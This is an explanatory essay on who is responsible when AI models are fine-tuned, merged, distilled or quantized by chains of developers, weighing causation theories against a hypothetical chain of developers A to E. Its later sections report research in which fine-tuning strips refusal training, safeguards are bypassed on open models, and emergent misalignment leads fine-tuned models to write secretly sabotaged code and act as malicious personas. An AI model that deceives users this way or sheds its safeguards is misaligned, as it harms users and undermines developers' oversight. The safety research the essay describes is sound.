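# Who is responsible when an AI model is modified by a chain of developers

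## How AI models are modified, and by whom

Many AI models have more than one maker. A company trains a large model at great expense, and other companies, researchers and hobbyists then adapt it. They train it further, blend it with other models, copy its behavior into a smaller one, or compress it so that it runs on a laptop. They can publish the result, and others can then modify it again. If someone uses the latest version to do harm, it is often hard to say who is responsible, because the company that trained the first model may never have heard of that version and the person who published it may have changed very little.

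The original developer trains a model, called the base model, from scratch on broad data. A downstream modifier is an independent party that later changes that model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) observes that lawmakers have concentrated on original developers, which makes sense because these developers tend to have the money and staff to reduce risks. But a modifier can undo the original developer's precautions, in which case rules that cover only the original developer may achieve little.

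### Weights and training compute

A language model is a large mathematical function that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behavior depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds to make each prediction. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Developers usually follow this with a shorter round of training to make the model follow instructions and decline dangerous requests.

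Developing an AI model produces a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish the file, making the model "open-weight", while others keep it on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

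The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections to the weights takes about four more. For a model with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the finished model takes only the first two operations per weight for each token.

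### Four kinds of modification

Some adaptations don't change the model's weights. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, ranks the ways of customizing a model from light to heavy. At the light end, a user only writes elaborate prompts, adjusts a setting for randomness, or connects the model to a store of company documents. Fine-tuning and distillation are at the heavy end.

**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on additional data. It uses the same algorithm as pre-training and changes all the weights, mostly by small amounts. The modifier normally needs access to the weights, but some companies with closed models offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads data and the company trains a private copy.

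A cheaper variant freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a small add-on. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For example, a block of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. LoRA keeps these fixed and adds to them the product of two thin blocks, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192. The modifier trains only the two thin blocks, which together hold 262,144 numbers, 0.4 percent as many as the original block. People often share the adapter as a separate file, which does nothing without the original model.

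**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models into one, usually without training. The simplest method takes a weighted average of the models' corresponding weights. The models must have the same architecture for their weights to correspond, and merging works best when they descend from the same base model. Merging needs no data or special hardware.

**Distillation** trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The modifier sends the teacher many questions, records the answers and uses them as training data. A modifier can therefore distil a closed model without having its weights, and none of the teacher's weights are copied into the student. Some versions also use the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which requires closer access to the teacher. The student is usually a small model that another party has pre-trained.

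**Quantization** stores a model's weights at lower precision. Developers commonly use 16 bits for each weight. A quantized version might use 4, so a program rounds each weight to one of 16 levels and keeps a scale factor for each small group of weights. This shrinks a model of 50 billion parameters from 100 gigabytes to about 25. Almost every weight changes a little, though the person quantizing the model normally wants its behavior to stay the same.

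The costs below are for a model with 50 billion parameters. They assume 100 million tokens of fine-tuning data and, for distillation, a billion tokens of answers and a student model with 5 billion parameters.

| Technique | Input | What changes | Rough cost (operations) | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Weights, new data | All the weights | 3 × 10^19 | Weights, or a hosted service |
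| Adapter | Weights, new data | Only the add-on | 2 × 10^19 | Weights, or a hosted service |
| Merging | Two or more sets of weights | A new, blended set | 10^11 | Weights |
| Distillation | Teacher's answers, a student model | The student's weights | 1.3 × 10^20 | Teacher's outputs only |
| Quantization | Weights, sometimes a little sample text | Precision of the weights | 10^11 for plain rounding | Weights |

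Pre-training the same model took 3 × 10^24 operations, more than 20,000 times the largest figure in the table. That ratio depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. A company that continues pre-training on hundreds of billions of tokens uses far more computation than a hobbyist who trains on a small set of examples, though both are fine-tuning in the broad sense.

### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

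A capability is something a model can do under favorable conditions, such as finding a flaw in software when someone asks in the right way. A tendency is how readily the model does it in ordinary use. A safeguard is anything a developer has put in place to block it.

Some safeguards survive a download better than others. A filter that screens requests on a company's servers is absent when someone runs the weights at home. Refusal training changes the weights, so its effects come with the download, but a modifier can undo them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains its model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier that overrides this training. Refusal training mainly changes the model's tendency to answer, and much of the underlying knowledge may remain as a latent capability, something the model can do but does not normally show.

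Modifying a model can raise the risk by adding to its abilities or weakening its safeguards. Williams and colleagues stress that neither has to be deliberate, since a legitimate improvement in a model's abilities may also help a criminal.

### How many modified models there are

Most of the public evidence on how models are modified, and by whom, comes from Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models for anyone to download. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. People who upload a model can name the one they started from, and researchers have used these entries to trace which models were built from which others.

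Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the records of 2,556,240 models in February 2026 and found usable links of descent for 750,495. After cleaning the data, they counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges, with some overlap. They had no category for distillation, so the counts probably omit most links between student and teacher models.

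*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It found 191,072 links in which one model was a fine-tuned version of another, 40,922 chains of two such links and 10,965 chains of three. Because each model in this part of the data has at most one parent, these counts mean that about one fine-tuned model in five came from a model that was itself fine-tuned, and about one in seventeen came from at least three successive rounds of fine-tuning. A few lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. In one example, a language model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen of these were direct offspring, and only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned versions, had offspring of their own.

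Long chains are thus a minority, and most modified models are not modified further. Wei and colleagues found that only 29,286 of the 685,139 models in their network had both a recorded parent and recorded descendants. Long chains also account for a minority of use, which is a better guide to potential harm than the number of uploads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) estimates that 7 percent of downloads go to models that have been through two or more rounds of modification, though on a site of this size that is still a great deal of use. All these figures leave out unrecorded links, and the three-link chains of Laufer and colleagues include only fine-tuning, so they exclude any chain that passes through a merge or a quantized version.

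The number of derivatives attributed to a model family depends heavily on what counts as a derivative. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most widely adapted family of open models. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open-source AI, counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, put the narrower count above 170,000 by the end of November. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads* (2026) reported that Alibaba had already claimed more than 300,000 in August. Most derivatives are adapters, which take little compute to make. They account for 94,320 of the 134,553 derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly*, a breakdown on Hugging Face.

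### Who the modifiers are

Developers without a company or university behind them accounted for 17 percent of downloads before 2022 and 39 percent in 2025, according to Hugging Face. Many are individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's models. One such group, Unsloth, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Unsloth publishes models that are quantized or ready for fine-tuning, so its models are often intermediate links in a chain.

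Large companies also modify other developers' models. Most open models above 100 billion parameters from the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise converted versions of Chinese ones, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary of the same summer report by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The chip maker AMD, for instance, uploaded many conversions of very large models without releasing a base model of that size.

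Some people who modify models advertise that they have removed safeguards. Several of the models trending on Hugging Face in late October 2026 had "uncensored" or a similar word in their names. One of them, a quantized image generator, had 2.18 million downloads.

Information tends to get lost as models are modified. Laufer and colleagues compared model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, and found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as those of the models derived from it. Licenses changed in 15 percent of the 320,065 cases of inheritance they examined, mostly toward fewer restrictions, and sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent model's terms. An original developer that forbids certain uses therefore cannot count on the prohibition reaching the last person in the chain.

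### A chain from A to E

A made-up case will help to compare the different rules for assigning responsibility.

Developer A trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and releases the weights. B fine-tunes it on technical data. C merges B's version with another model that descends from A's. D distils the merged model into a small one. E quantizes the small model and distributes it, and a user causes harm with E's version.

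Suppose A's model is the 50-billion-parameter model from the calculation above, and B trains it on 100 million tokens. B's training compute is then 3 × 10^19 FLOP. This is one hundred-thousandth of A's, far below the one-third share at which European guidance treats a modifier as the developer of a new model. C and E do no training. D trains a student model, but it contains none of A's weights. If the student has 5 billion parameters, E can shrink it from 10 gigabytes to about 2.5, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

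### Three senses of responsibility

Calling one of these parties responsible may mean that it caused the harm. Hacker and Holweg regard any output of a customized model as the joint product of the original developer and the customizer. This seems right, but it does not settle how to divide the credit or blame between them, and theories of causation give different answers.

Responsibility may also mean that a party owes duties to a regulator, such as testing a model, documenting it or reporting accidents. These duties apply whether or not anyone is harmed. Under the EU's AI Act they fall mainly on the provider, the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In a third sense, responsibility means that a party owes the victim compensation under the law of negligence or of defective products.

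The developer who breached a duty, the one who contributed to the harm, and the one who must pay for it may be different. A might breach a duty by failing to document its model, even if that failure did not contribute to anything the user did. A legislature could make E pay the victim because E put the product into circulation, even if the dangerous ability came from B's data. E would then have to recover the money from B. Hacker and Holweg warn that people often overlook the difference between regulatory duties and liability. They would still like the two to match, so that a modifier who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also counts as a new manufacturer under product liability law.

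Regulatory duties have their own practical difficulty because they require someone to look for dangers in advance. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks in its own changes, while an original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make. In the example, A has never seen B's data, and E may not know that B exists.

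## What it means to cause a harmful capability

Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about what makes one event a cause of another, and their accounts identify different parties in the chain from A to E as causes. In a variation on the example, A's training gives the model some dangerous knowledge, and both that knowledge and A's refusal training survive the changes that B, C and D make. E then removes the refusals before quantizing and distributing the model.

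Strictly speaking, A alone created the dangerous capability, and E changed only the model's tendency to show it. But a capability that nobody can reach does little harm, so the outcome to explain is a model that gives dangerous help when asked. Any resulting injury is a separate outcome, which the user also helps cause. A party can help create the dangerous model without being to blame for what the user does with it.

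### The but-for test

Under the simplest test, a party's act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for that act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces this test back at least to David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in civil injury cases. The model would have lacked the knowledge without A's training and would have refused without E's change, so A and E are both but-for causes.

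D may be one too, depending on what would have happened without D's small model. E might have given up, or might have unlocked another small model instead. Michael Moore's *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this vagueness as a general weakness of the test. In one of its examples, someone destroys a ship's life preserver, and a sailor who needs it later drowns. Whether the destruction made a difference depends on whether we imagine that the life preserver would otherwise have been intact or lost to heavy seas.

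The test also fails when there are two causes and either would have been enough. Suppose now that A's model lacks the dangerous knowledge, but B's technical data contains it. So does the data used to train the other model in C's merge, which was made by a developer called F. The merged model would have the knowledge if either parent had it. Removing only B's data or only F's would therefore leave the knowledge in the merged model. Neither B nor F is a but-for cause, so by this test the knowledge seems to have come from nobody's data.

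The philosopher J. L. Mackie answered that the two causes together make up the cause. A draft encyclopedia entry also called *Causation in the Law*, on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, objects that people who act separately do not become joint actors just because a theory requires it. This objection applies to B and F, who may never have heard of each other.

A similar problem arises when one cause produces a result just before another would have. Halpern uses a standard story in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw is plainly the cause, yet the bottle would have broken without it. In the same way, E might publish an unlocked model a day before another developer, G, publishes an equally good one. If a user does harm with E's model, E can point out that the user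 would otherwise have used G's. G could make the same excuse if the user had picked G's model instead.

One repair is to describe the outcome in more detail. Without E, nobody would have obtained dangerous help from this particular file on this particular day. Moore warns that enough detail makes everything a cause of everything else. For example, if the outcome is described as harm done with a file of a certain name, whoever chose that name would count as a cause.

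### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a different test in *Causation in the Law* (1959). The law professor Richard Wright later developed it and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause under this test if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it.

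In the merging case, B's data and C's merge form such a set, along with background conditions such as working hardware. Without B's data, the rest of that set is not sufficient. F's data and C's merge form another such set. B and F are therefore both causes, and so is C, whose merge belongs to both sets. When A supplies the knowledge and E removes the refusals, the test agrees with the but-for test, because the only sufficient set contains both acts.

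Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars thought Wright's version of the test an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, says that academics generally accept the test and that courts aware of it increasingly do too. Wright separates what caused a harm from who is legally responsible and who finally pays. On that view, counting A, B, C and F all as causes is not a defect in the test.

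Halpern objects that nobody has defined "sufficient" clearly enough. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause of it. Wright replies that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern answers that this extra condition adds nothing to sufficiency, since she dies whether or not it holds. The same problem arises for G, whose unlocked model was available to a user who never opened it.

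The test also relies on generalizations about what leads to what. Honoré acknowledges in *Causation in the Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) that critics find such generalizations reliable mainly for inorganic physical processes and much less so for human decisions. A chain of developers involves both. One can rerun a merge to see what it produces, but it is harder to say whether E would have unlocked some other model.

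### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to remove the ambiguity with mathematics. In their approach, one first writes down the relevant facts as variables and then an equation for how each depends on the others. Let K be 1 if A's training supplies the knowledge, R be 1 if E removes the refusals, and H be 1 if the resulting model gives dangerous help. Because both acts are necessary,

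H = min(K, R).

In the merging case, where either B's data or F's data is enough to produce the harmful capability, the equation is H = max(B, F). An act is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of fixing the other variables, possibly at values they did not really have, under which the outcome depends on the act. The act must also still produce the outcome under that setting, even if one puts any of the intermediate steps back to how they really were.
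3. The description of the cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match can cause a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing cannot.

To test whether B is a cause in the merging case, we set F to 0. H is then 1 if B supplied the data and 0 if not, so B is a cause. The same reasoning applies to F. The clause about intermediate steps rules out G as a cause. If E had not published, the harm might have depended on G's model, but the user never ran that model, and when we hold that fact fixed, G's publication does not lead to harm.

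This works only if the equations include a variable for which file the user ran. Halpern argues more generally that evidence must distinguish the rival causes. For example, the side on which a bullet entered can show who fired it. Without a record of which file the user ran, the formal definition cannot separate E from G.

The definition also allows one event to cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. For example, A's refusal training caused E to remove the refusals, since otherwise there would have been nothing to remove, and the removal caused the model to comply. But the refusal training did not cause the model to comply, because a model that never had it would have complied anyway. A's responsibility therefore has to rest on having supplied the knowledge or released the weights, not merely on having added a safeguard that someone then removed.

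Whether something counts as a cause depends on the choice of variables, which Halpern regards as an advantage. A fire needs oxygen, but an investigator normally treats oxygen as part of the background, and in the formal definition background facts cannot be causes. People who agree on every event in the chain can therefore disagree about whether A is a cause. Someone who takes freely available weights for granted will treat A's release of them as background, while someone who thinks A should have kept them private will make the release a variable and so count A as a cause.

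Theorists have not agreed on a definition of causation either. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Beckers counts dozens of variations inspired by Pearl's approach and doubts that testing them against intuitions about examples can produce a consensus. Beckers combines that method with the idea behind NESS, producing twelve more definitions and recommending one. Wright rejects counterfactual analyses, but *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) shows that structural equations can also express the NESS test.

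### Degrees of responsibility and blame

All these tests give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend actual causation to a number between 0 and 1. A party that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. A party that is a cause has

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party's act decisive.

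Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner takes all eleven votes, no single vote was decisive. Five other people would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before one more switch could change the winner. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. If the result was 6–5, no one else would have to switch first, so each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of 1/(0 + 1), or 1.

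When A supplies the knowledge and E removes the refusals, each act is decisive, so A and E both have a degree of responsibility of 1. This equal score is the central difficulty in using counterfactuals to identify the responsible party. A may have used a hundred thousand times as much computation as E, and E may have acted with full knowledge of the danger, but neither fact affects the result. In the merging case, B and F each have a degree of 1/2, because one other change would make either decisive.

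Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and considers alternatives. The degree could fall faster as k rises, or depend on how many different changes would make an act decisive. Some variables could also be given more weight than others, though someone would have to choose the weights. None of these alternatives would give A and E different degrees, since both are already decisive without any change.

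Parties can differ in how much they are to blame because of what they knew. Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

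Suppose A thought there was a 20 percent chance that its model held the dangerous knowledge and, independently, a 50 percent chance that someone would remove the refusals. A's degree of blame is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. E's degree of blame is 1 because E tried out the unlocked model before publishing it. But a developer should not be able to lower its blame by avoiding tests. Halpern notes that a court may ask what someone ought to have known. By that standard, A's degree of blame rises to 0.5 if a reasonable developer would have tested the model and found the knowledge.

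These numbers still leave out much that matters morally. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately ignore intentions and the alternatives open to each party, so a developer that released its weights to help medical research gets the same score as one that released them to embarrass a competitor.

### Dividing the whole into shares

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, the six winning voters' degrees add up to 6, and those of A and E add up to 2. A court or regulator that wants to divide a fixed sum therefore needs another method.

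The usual mathematical tool is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine the parties making their contributions one at a time, and note how much each one adds on arrival. A party's share is the average of what it adds over every possible order. With n parties, the share of party i is

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

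where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parties in the group, and v is 1 if a group's contributions would produce the outcome and 0 if not.

A and E can come in two orders. Whichever comes second adds the whole outcome, because neither produces it alone. Each party therefore adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to a share of one half. In the merging case, B and F also get one half each, because whichever comes first produces the outcome alone.

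| Case | But-for causes | NESS causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplies knowledge, E removes refusals | Both | Both | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| B and F each supply enough data | Neither | Both | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| 11–0 vote | No voter | All eleven | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |
| 6–5 vote | The six winning voters | The six winning voters | 1 each | 1/6 each |

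The shares become unequal when some parties are easier to replace than others. Suppose nine people independently unlock A's model and publish the results. A's contribution now produces the outcome in every order except those in which A comes first, so A's share is 9/10 and each of the nine gets 1/90. This may seem a good reason to hold A responsible, since only A's contribution has no substitute. However, a person who deliberately unlocks a dangerous model can also reduce their share by joining others who do the same.

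Averaging over orders that could never occur is somewhat artificial, since E cannot remove refusals from a model that does not yet exist. But if only the real order counts, E adds everything and A adds nothing, which seems no fairer. The draft on Gardner's website raises a deeper doubt about dividing causal contribution at all. One party's contribution does not reduce another's, since a hired killer contributes just as much to a death as one who acts alone. Lawyers can easily assume that causal contribution is finite because compensation is. On this view, the Shapley value is a way to divide compensation and does not measure how much anyone caused.

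In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) observe that formal accounts of responsibility like these are hard to apply to something as complex as training. They instead estimate how a model's behavior would have differed without a given training stage.

### Ways of picking out one party

Hart and Honoré thought that people ordinarily mean something narrower by "cause". Someone who asks why a building burned down wants to know what unusual event started the fire, such as a spark in a store of chemicals, and takes the oxygen for granted. A deliberate act aimed at the result is an especially satisfying explanation, and people tend to stop looking once they find one. Hart and Honoré concluded that when a second person exploits the situation without acting together with the first, the second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first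 of responsibility.

Halpern illustrates the idea with spilled gasoline. If Anne negligently spills it and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette, Anne is a cause of the fire. If Bob instead throws the cigarette to start a fire, the law traditionally no longer treats Anne as a cause, even though she did the same thing.

Honoré defends the limit by appealing to personal identity. A student who passes an examination would not have done so without parents, teachers and doctors. If they all had as much claim to the success as the student, no one's achievements would be distinctively their own, and the same is true of failures. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams took the stricter view that only the last person to exercise free choice, along with any accomplices, is responsible for the result.

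The philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed with Hart and Honoré. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, he saw no mystery in one person causing another's voluntary act. In his view, the more expectable the act, the less likely it is to break the causal link between the earlier person and the outcome. An act might be expectable because people commonly behave that way, or because the earlier person had special information about the later person's inclinations.

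This counts against A. Versions labelled "uncensored" are among the trending models on Hugging Face, so a developer that publishes weights there can expect someone to remove the model's refusals. But whether A could foresee what happened depends on how specifically we describe it. A could foresee that somebody would unlock the model, but could hardly have foreseen that E would unlock a distilled copy of a merge involving B's version.

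Foreseeability is also an odd test of causation. Honoré classes it as non-causal, because it concerns what a person could have known. Moore adds that it is often redundant. If a court has already found a developer careless for ignoring a foreseeable danger, asking again whether the danger was foreseeable adds nothing. Some lawyers therefore ask whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct careless. If dropping a can of nitroglycerin is negligent because it might explode, that negligence does not extend to a death that results from the can cutting someone's toe. Likewise, if A carelessly released a model without checking its knowledge of chemistry, and someone used it to break into a bank's computers, the harm would have little to do with the carelessness.

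Another way to select a party is to look for a departure from a norm. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock add a ranking of situations from more to less normal and ignore any counterfactual less normal than what happened. When a patient stays ill because nobody treated him, this picks out the doctor assigned to him and not the other ninety-nine in the hospital, any of whom could have helped. Norms may come from what usually happens, morality, convention or law. A seat belt that falls below the legal standard can count as the cause of a death, but if a compliant belt breaks in an extreme crash, people blame the crash.

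Which developer's conduct counts as abnormal depends on which norm one starts with. If A's license forbids removing the refusals, E's act is abnormal. If developers unlock models routinely and responsible companies test for dangerous knowledge before release, A's failure to test is abnormal instead. Halpern concedes that a suitable ranking of what is normal can make almost any causal claim false. The circularity is a particular problem for lawmakers. A legislature that gives E a duty makes E's breach abnormal, so it cannot cite that abnormality as its reason for choosing E.

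### Is the last deliberate modifier the cause?

Many people would still say that E is the cause, because E knowingly removed the safeguard. This argument depends on four premises, and there is an objection to each.

1. *Without E's act, the model would have refused.* This is true in the example, but it is equally true that without A's training the model would have had nothing dangerous to say. If G was about to publish the same thing, the premise does not even show that E made a difference to the user.

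2. *E acted freely and knew what the change would do.* E may have wanted only a model that refuses fewer harmless questions, without knowing what A's training or B's data had put there. In the original version of the chain, E merely quantizes the model and expects its behavior to stay the same.

3. *A free and informed act cuts the link between earlier acts and the outcome.* *Novus Actus and Beyond* gives the counterexample of a police officer who fires at a suspect and kills the person the suspect is using as a human shield. The officer fires deliberately, and a civil court may hold the officer liable for negligence, but criminal courts still attribute the death to the suspect. The draft on Gardner's website asks more generally why adding a later contribution should subtract an earlier one.

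4. *Nobody after E made a similar choice.* If the user set out to hurt someone, this is false. The reasoning that lets E displace A then lets the user displace E.

The last objection is the most damaging because it uses the argument's own principle against its conclusion. A defender could reply that the outcome in question is the dangerous model, and that E was the last person to choose that. This is fair, but the defender must then give up the claim that E alone caused the injury. If the user instead does harm by accident, E's choice is the last deliberate one, but E still did not intend the injury, so E is closer to the careless Bob than to the arsonist.

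A better argument for treating A leniently uses the distinction, made in the draft on Gardner's website, between giving people a reason to act and giving them an opportunity. People seem to bear more of the risk of what they give others a reason to do, and A gave E only an opportunity. However, the draft expresses doubt that this distinction is causal and presents it as a judgment about who should bear a risk. The distinction supports asking more of E than of A, but it doesn't show that A had no part in causing the harm.

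### The problem of many hands

Every version of the example so far has had at least one party who did something questionable, but a longer chain may have none. Suppose that producing a dangerous model takes all five steps from A to E, and that each party reasonably estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the other four will happen. Each party then has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.01. They all helped to cause the danger, but none of them did anything very wrong.

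The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is in charge can be unfair if that person knew little, and blaming the whole organization can leave no individual accountable. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and what they could have done differently.

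Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included programming errors, poor testing and the lack of a mechanical safeguard, and different people were behind them. Nissenbaum worried that when no single person is plainly at fault, nobody answers for the harm or has much reason to prevent the next one. Her remedies included strict liability for defective software, which makes a producer pay for the harm even if it wasn't careless.

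Responsibility is in some ways harder to assign in a chain of model developers. Thompson's officials and the makers of the Therac-25 worked within organizations that had managers and files. In a chain, developer A cannot give developer E instructions and may have no way of learning that E exists. Thompson recommends judging each party on its own contribution, but this requires records that people who pass models along often fail to keep.

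The law can hold someone responsible for harm without finding a single cause. Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes people who are responsible because they caused harm from those responsible because they bear the risk of it, as employers do for the wrongs of their employees. Legal economists go further and would often place liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That might be A, who can test the base model once for everyone downstream, or E, who decides whether to publish the unlocked version.

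## Fine-tuning: adding a capability or releasing one already there

A fine-tuned model may give dangerous help that its base model refused to give for several reasons. The modifier may have weakened the model's refusals, in which case the knowledge came from the original developer. The modifier's data may have taught the model something new. Or the modifier may have trained the model for a harmless purpose and caused a harmful side effect. A user sees the same behavior in each case, but it originates with different parties. Experiments on fine-tuning can help distinguish these cases.

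### Releasing a capability

The best-known early experiment is by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models that had refusal training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2, on a handful of harmful examples each. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' own policies prohibit. Another model, GPT-4, scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that got a 5.

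For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that share rose from 1.8 percent to 88.8 percent after training on ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents. For Llama 2 it rose from 0.3 percent to 50 percent with ten examples and to 80 percent with fifty.

Ten examples cannot have taught a model much about malware, fraud and nine other subjects. Any ability the models had in these areas must have been there already, and the fine-tuning led them to use it. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made only "relatively surface-level changes". A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a similar view, that safety fine-tuning often puts a "wrapper" around a model's abilities without removing them.

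However, GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the rules, not whether it would have worked, so a model that gave useless instructions for a crime could still score a 5. The results therefore show a large change in the models' tendency to comply, but they don't show how much dangerous knowledge the models had.

Safeguards on open models are still easy to defeat. Researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit, got past the safeguards on all 21 popular open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). So in the chain from A to E, if A's model has dangerous knowledge that it refuses to share, E needs very little data or computation to release that knowledge.

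### Side effects that nobody intended

A modifier can weaken refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful requests whose answers got the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. The researchers suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse.

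A careful modifier can limit this damage. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8 to 19.7 percent, still well above its level before fine-tuning. Training settings more aggressive than the official ones generally made the damage to Llama 2 worse.

The result also depends on the model. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca severely weakened the safeguards of Qwen2.5 but caused no obvious drop in safety for Llama 3. Two modifiers could therefore fine-tune their models in the same way, with the same good intentions, and only one end up with an unsafe model because of what the original developers had done. It would be odd to say that this modifier alone caused the problem, though they could have found it by testing the model before publishing it.

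A stranger side effect is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) credits its discovery to Betley and colleagues in 2025. Models they fine-tuned on code with security flaws began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. When the researchers presented almost identical code as material for a security course, most of this wider misbehavior disappeared. Since the code had barely changed, the models must have been picking up something else, such as the apparent intent behind it.

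The leading explanation involves personas, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defines as consistent qualities in a model's behavior, beliefs or style that result from its training and the context. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. If fine-tuning rewards it for writing sabotaged code without telling the user, the easiest adjustment may be to act more like a malicious character in general.

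*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* examined a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, to test whether fine-tuning adds misaligned behavior or releases something already there. The researchers found a small set of activation patterns that were associated with a malicious persona and existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned behavior from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned behavior at rates of up to 45.4 percent. These results are good evidence that the modifier's data amplified something the base model already had.

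To find out where such patterns come from, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from an open pre-training collection for text that activated them. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers derived from this content reliably made models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. The original developer's data may therefore have taught the model what such characters are like, and the modifier's data may have taught it to act like one when answering users.

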